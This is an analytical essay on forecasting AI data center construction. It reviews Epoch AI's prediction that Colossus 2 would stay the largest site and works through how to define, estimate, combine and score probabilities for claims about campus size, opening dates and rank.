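The forecast depends on Epoch having found every serious rival, and on none of them opening much earlier than expected. Epoch also didn't define "meaningfully", which mattered because Epoch expected both Prometheus and Abilene to reach about 1.0 million H100-equivalents by November 2026, only about 10% below Colossus 2.

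The forecast has held so far. The closest rival in late November was Abilene, with 1.019 million H100-equivalents, below the 1.112 million that Colossus 2 had in June. Prometheus was well short of the expected 1.0 million. Cedar Rapids was due to open in mid-November with 990,000, but it wasn't among the top five later that month, so it was either late or smaller than expected.

Epoch was less accurate about the size of the record. It expected the record to stay at about 1.1 million until late 2027 and then return to its earlier growth trend. But Colossus 2 grew by a third, to 1.475 million, by late November 2026. Epoch's trend line gives about 1.4 million for that date, so the record returned to trend roughly a year earlier than forecast. The site Epoch named still holds the record, but the forecast already underestimates how much computing a single site can have.

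Colossus 2 has become harder to overtake as it has grown. A rival now needs to pass 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or 1.824 million if Epoch's projection for February 2027 is right. Epoch has cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million to 2.25 million, and Crusoe has reduced the number of buildings planned at Goodnight. If Musk did double Colossus 2, it would have about 2.95 million, and neither Cedar Rapids nor Goodnight would pass it on current plans, though Hyperion still could.

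The forecast could turn out wrong if a site from the June list opens early. Goodnight would have to open at least three months ahead of schedule and Cedar Rapids four and a half, but most of the sites Epoch has forecast were late.

Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin could also pass Colossus 2's present size by the end of June 2027, but this is unlikely. Epoch expected the campus to have about 890,000 H100-equivalents in February 2027, and each of the nine new buildings there should add about 400,000, so two of them would be enough. Those two would have to open about 13 months after crews were seen grading the land, and SynMax puts the typical time from clearing to opening at 21 months.

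## How sure should a forecaster be?

A probability is useful only if it is attached to a claim that other people can check. The forecaster can then start from how often similar projects met their dates, adjust for what is known about the project in question, and allow for errors in its estimated size.

In a hypothetical example, a developer says in December 2026 that its campus of eight equal buildings will be "the state's first gigawatt data center, online in 2027". An analyst estimates that the finished campus will have 1.2 GW of facility power.

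### From a slogan to a clear claim

The developer's sentence leaves out the site's boundary, the kind of power, the meaning of "online", the exact deadline, and who decides.

The campus boundary in a forecast matters because campuses grow. At Abilene, Microsoft has taken a 900 MW site next to OpenAI's 1.2 GW campus, so a claim about "Abilene" could cover either site or both. Listing the buildings by address or permit number avoids this ambiguity.

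Abilene also shows why the kind of power matters, because whether it counts as a gigawatt site depends on its peak PUE. Outsiders rarely know the true PUE, so the simplest solution is to state an assumed value in the claim. The claim should also specify whether it is about capacity or actual use. Epoch AI ranks sites by the power they can draw, but a 1.2 GW campus running at 70% of capacity would draw only 840 MW. On the play-money prediction market Manifold, the question *100GW AI training run before 2031?* is about actual use, including cooling, through most of a training run. A commenter still had to ask whether post-training and training spread across several sites would count.

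"Online" could mean anything from the first electrical load to a full building of working chips. Epoch AI dates a site's first operation from the first sign of load or from evidence such as images of a finished building with power and cooling. Manifold's *When will there be ≥10GW of data center capacity in space?* is stricter and counts a facility only after it has run continuously for at least 30 days.

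A claim needs one deadline for the event and a later one for the evidence. On September 10, 2026, Oracle made an announcement about Abilene that included buildings it had delivered earlier, so someone who tried on September 1 to settle how many had been delivered by the end of August would probably have counted too few.

The last choice is which source will settle the forecast, and on what date. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI published an article that put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW. Oracle then posted that only 200 MW was operational, and by April 23 Epoch AI had changed its figure to 0.3 GW. A claim that Abilene was above 0.5 GW "according to Epoch" would have been true on April 17 and false on April 23.

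The source used to settle a forecast also changes what the forecaster has to predict. If that source is Epoch, the forecaster is predicting Epoch's estimate, including any error in it. A forecaster whose prediction will be checked against a utility record instead has to allow for the chance that Epoch's estimate is wrong.

A clear version of the developer's claim might read:

> On December 31, 2027, the eight buildings in the county permit will have at least 1 GW of facility power capacity, calculated as IT power times 1.4. A building counts once its chips have been running for 30 days. The answer will be based on company filings and utility records available by March 31, 2028, or on Epoch AI's estimate on that day if there are none.

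The claim that a data center was first needs its own sentence, stating that no other AI data center in the state met the same test earlier. The forecaster can then score this claim separately from the claim that the data center met the test.

### Starting from other projects

In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people predicting how a project will go concentrate on its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. They proposed a correction in five steps:

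1. Choose a class of similar past cases.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new case.
4. Judge how well such estimates usually predict outcomes.
5. Move the estimate toward the class average, using the answer to step 4.

The last step has a formula:

- corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between estimates and outcomes. The forecaster uses the class average if estimates are worthless (r = 0) and leaves the estimate unchanged if they are perfect (r = 1). Suppose a developer promises to finish a building 300 days after the first structure goes up, while SynMax's typical time is 413 days. With an r of 0.5, the corrected estimate is about 357 days.

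Bent Flyvbjerg turned this into a planning procedure called *reference class forecasting*, which he described in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). It was used early on for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255 million. The line's promoters had added a contingency that brought the budget to about £320 million. Judging by past rail projects, an 80% chance of staying within budget would have required adding 57% to the base cost, for a total of about £400 million.

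The same method works for dates. One in ten of the large data centers in the Federal Reserve economists' sample took 35 months or longer to build, so a developer who wants to be 90% sure of meeting a promised completion date should allow about 35 months for construction.

Choosing which projects to compare against is the hardest part. The invented campus is under construction and due in about a year, so it should be compared with projects that were about as close to opening. Half to three-quarters of those have opened on time. Goldman Sachs' allowance of 60% for capacity due in the next year is a reasonable starting point. Using all announced projects would give a much lower figure, because many are never built.

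Next, the forecaster adjusts for the stage of construction. Suppose the first steel for the campus's last building went up in mid-August 2026. Adding 413 days gives a completion date at the end of September 2027. Microsoft's first building at Fairwater, in Wisconsin, took about three more months to start up, and allowing the same time here would move the date to the end of December. The deadline therefore falls on the median date, so the chance of meeting it is 50%.

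The developer's record, power supply and permits can move that figure further. It is easiest to make these adjustments in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the developer's last campus opened several months late, but this one already has a grid connection and an air permit:

| Evidence | Adjustment | Odds of meeting the date | Probability |
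|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | 1.50 | 60% |
| Deadline falls at the median date | Reset to 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Developer's last campus was late | × 0.7 | 0.70 | 41% |
| Grid connection and permit in place | × 1.4 | 0.98 | 49% |

The 0.7 and 1.4 are judgments. The adjustment for construction has better support. In SynMax's test, about 31% of capacity opened on time when the stated date was before SynMax's median, compared with about 91% when the stated date was after it.

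Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. If a developer slowed construction because it had no power supply, the stage of construction already reflects part of that problem. When two pieces of evidence overlap like this, the second should change the odds less than it would alone.

### Combining size, date and rank

Suppose the forecaster rounds the chance of meeting the date to 50%. The campus also has to be large enough. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the errors are lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the calculation for an estimate of 1.2 GW is:

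- standard deviation of the error: ln 1.4 ÷ 1.28 ≈ 0.263
- distance from the estimate to 1 GW: ln 1.2 ≈ 0.182, or 0.69 standard deviations
- chance that the true figure is at least 1 GW: about 76%
- chance that it is also on time, if the two are independent: 0.76 × 0.50 ≈ 38%

The developer will probably miss at least one part of the claim, even though the central estimate is 20% above the threshold and the chance of meeting the date is about even. The 76% probability accounts for errors in estimating the planned equipment. The developer could also change the plan, so the true probability is somewhat lower.

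The two parts may not be independent. A shortage of chillers could leave a campus both late and smaller than planned, which would make timing and size positively correlated. A correlation of 0.5 raises the joint chance of being on time and large enough from 38% to 44%. But a campus larger than estimated has more equipment to install and test, which could delay it. A correlation of −0.5 lowers the joint chance to 31%. Whatever the relationship, the joint chance must be between 26% and 50%.

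**Adding the rank claim.** Suppose one rival in the same state has the same expected date, with the same uncertainty, and is certain to be large enough. If the two dates are independent and the campus is on time, there is a 50% chance that the rival is late and the campus comes first. There is also a 50% chance that the rival is on time too, in which case each is equally likely to be first. An on-time campus therefore has a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% chance of coming first, and the chance that the whole claim comes true is 0.38 × 0.75, or about 28%. Multiplying 38% by the campus's overall 50% chance of coming first would give 19%, which is too low because a campus that meets its date has a better than even chance of beating its rival.

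If the two dates have a correlation of 0.5, learning that the invented campus is on time raises the chance that its rival is also on time from 50% to 67%. The campus's chance of coming first, given that it is on time, falls to 67%, and the probability of the whole claim falls to 25%. If the rival also has only a 76% chance of being large enough, the claim's probability with independent errors rises from 28% to about 31%.

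These figures are based on the whole campus opening at once, so they are too pessimistic for a campus that opens in stages. With seven of its eight buildings running, the campus would have an estimated 1.05 GW and a 57% chance of actually having at least 1 GW. A 25% chance that only the last building is late would therefore add about 14 percentage points to the 38%, for a total of 52%. The forecaster should look for the building that takes the site past the threshold, which may not be the last one.

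### Scoring the forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no claim, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The forecaster averages this over many claims, and lower is better. A 38% forecast scores 0.14 if the claim turns out false and 0.38 if it turns out true. (Brier's original version adds the errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score.)

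If a share *p* of claims come true and a forecaster always states the probability *q*, the average score is:

- p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

When half of such claims come true, a forecaster who always says 90% scores 0.41, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 0.16 difference is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. This penalty is zero only when the stated probability equals the true one, so a forecaster can't improve the expected score by exaggerating.

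Always stating the base rate avoids that penalty, but it doesn't distinguish projects that will be late from those that won't. In SynMax's test, half of the capacity opened on time, so giving every project a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, weighted by capacity. Giving projects a 31% chance when the stated date was before SynMax's median, and 91% otherwise, would have scored about 0.17. The difference overstates the benefit of checking construction progress, because the percentages come from the projects being scored, but it gives a rough idea of its size.

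Words such as "likely" can't be scored this way without assuming a probability. In November 2025, Epoch AI said that five sites would likely reach 1 GW in 2026, and by its later estimates three did. If "likely" meant 60%, the score is 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If it meant 90%, the score is 0.33, worse than always saying 50%.

### How much do five late sites prove?

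None of those five sites reached 1 GW in the month Epoch forecast. That record sounds damning, but it is compatible with a method that gets a date right more than four times in ten. If the true on-time rate is *p* and the sites are independent, the chance of five misses is (1 − p)⁵. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p ≈ 45%

It would take 29 independent misses in a row to bring the bound below 10%.

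The sites weren't fully independent either, since they needed similar chips and equipment and Epoch used similar methods for all of them. A common rough correction divides the number of cases, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.25, five sites provide about as much information as 2.5 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 70%, close to the 72% on-time rate in Goldman Sachs' data.

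A forecaster can combine the five misses with the base rate. Suppose the forecaster starts with a base rate of 60% and gives it the weight of ten past cases, six of them on time. Adding the five misses makes six on time out of 15, or 40%. If the five misses count as only 2.5 cases, the result is 48%. The weight of ten is a judgment. A forecaster with more confidence in the base rate would use a larger weight, so the misses would lower the estimate less.

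### What have forecasting platforms found?

Forecasting platforms so far offer little evidence about construction dates, although they should be a good source of scored predictions because they record the wording, the probabilities and the outcome.

One of the few settled questions, on Manifold, was whether OpenAI or Microsoft would confirm by the end of 2024 that it planned something like "Stargate", a supercomputer rumored to cost $100 billion. In mid-December, the market put the chance at 10%. The question resolved "no" on January 1, 2025, which gives that forecast an excellent score of 0.01. But OpenAI announced Stargate later that month, according to Baxtel's industry directory page *OpenAI*. The traders were right about the deadline, but anyone who took the low probability as evidence that the project wasn't real would have been wrong.

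A more relevant question, Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* (2025), is due to close on December 18, 2026. It asks for the capacity of the largest American data center planned for completion by the end of 2030. The answer will come from a specified column of Epoch's database, downloaded at about 5 p.m. Eastern. When the question opened in December 2025, the largest such data center was Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 3,328 MW.

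Fairwater is still the largest planned site in Epoch's figures, at 2,263 MW of IT power. The earlier figure was probably facility power, which would now be about 2,716 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. The question is carefully worded, but it refers to a column called "Power (MW)" without specifying which kind of power it means. Both current figures are in the question's lowest range, under 3,000 MW, though a peak PUE above 1.33 would put facility power in the next range. An 85% chance for the lowest range seems reasonable.

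Other questions are less directly about construction:

- The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2025) asks whether anyone will use at least 10²⁷ operations to train an AI model before June 2027. This question also relies on Epoch's data, and the administrators will wait for Epoch's estimate before settling it. But it is about computing used in training, which depends on how long a company runs its chips as well as how many it has.
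- On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question by the user dougiebuckets (2025) asks whether work toward a nuclear-powered data center at an American military base will begin by the end of 2028. In late October 2025, 24 forecasters put the chance at 56%.
- A Manifold question on whether any single data center will sign a power deal of at least 1 GW closes on December 31, 2026. It had attracted only one trader, so its price says little about what a crowd believes.

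The larger exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, have concentrated on contracts on the price of computing. Fortune (2026) reports that their combined offerings are tiny compared with the market for oil futures. A low price for computing might mean that plenty of capacity is opening or that demand has fallen, and it doesn't show whether a particular campus is on time.

More trading wouldn't solve the wording problem, although Astral Codex Ten's prediction market column, *Mantic Monday*, argues that markets have handled disputed outcomes about as well as possible. For data centers, even the starting capacity can be unclear. FutureSearch's *How many gigawatts of total AI data center capacity will OpenAI have operational by the end of 2027?* gives a central forecast of about 2.2 GW, but puts Abilene's capacity in May 2026 at anywhere from 0.3 to 1 GW. Someone scoring the forecast would need to know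 which definition of capacity it uses.

### Do fast builders make old base rates misleading?

The case for ignoring old base rates is that companies now build data centers differently. In September 2024, Elon Musk said xAI had brought its first Colossus cluster of 100,000 chips online in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Meta has installed chips in tents before finishing permanent buildings. SynMax credits standardized modular designs and closer control of suppliers for the shorter construction times it found in 2025.

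Forecasters have also underestimated the industry as a whole. According to Utility Dive, almost every US region ended 2025 with more data center capacity than the research firm BloombergNEF had expected, with the biggest difference in Texas. BloombergNEF's analysts considered a 1 GW project large a year earlier, but they now track more than 70 projects of that size in the industry's pipeline.

These are good reasons to use recent construction times, but much weaker reasons to expect projects to open on time, because a company that builds faster can also promise earlier dates. Colossus 2, for example, reached 1 GW sooner than older construction times suggested, but later than xAI had projected.

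National totals can also match or beat forecasts even when many projects are late, because newly added projects can make up the difference, as they mostly did in SynMax's test. BloombergNEF's underestimate may have a similar explanation.

One fast project is also weak evidence that a company will build the next one as quickly. Meta had the fastest project in SynMax's 2025 data, but Meta's average across 11 projects was slower than the industry average. At Abilene, Crusoe put up the first two buildings in record time but then fell behind schedule, according to Cleanview.

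A forecaster can account for fast builders without discarding the base rate. They should estimate construction times from recent projects that used similar methods. If there are only a few, Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives an estimate between the times for those projects and the times for the wider class. The forecaster should adjust the on-time rate only if there is evidence that the company has met its own dates.

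SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to build about 10 GW by the end of 2027, the boldest current claim about a fast builder. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had roughly 2 GW of facility power in late November 2026, so it would have to add about 8 GW in 13 months. At SynMax's typical pace, a building due by the end of 2027 needed its first structure by mid-November 2026. To reach 1 GW at each of eight new sites by the same deadline, at the pace of Colossus 2, SpaceX would have had to start clearing all eight by about mid-September 2026. An analyst with recent images could check how many were under way by then. SemiAnalysis has shared its list of suitable sites only with subscribers, and "build" could mean finishing the shells or running the chips, so the claim would need rewording before anyone could score it.

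A smaller claim about the same company, that Epoch AI's database will list Colossus 2 at 1,500 MW or more on March 31, 2027, will be easier to settle. In August 2026, Epoch projected that the site would reach 1,531 MW of IT power in the first quarter of 2027, and its list of record-holders dates that to February 25. The site was already at 1,246 MW in late November, and Epoch has often added planned expansions when their expected dates arrived, even without new evidence. But xAI missed its earlier schedules for both 1 GW and 1.5 GW. Together, these considerations justify raising the probability from a base rate of 60% to about 65%.
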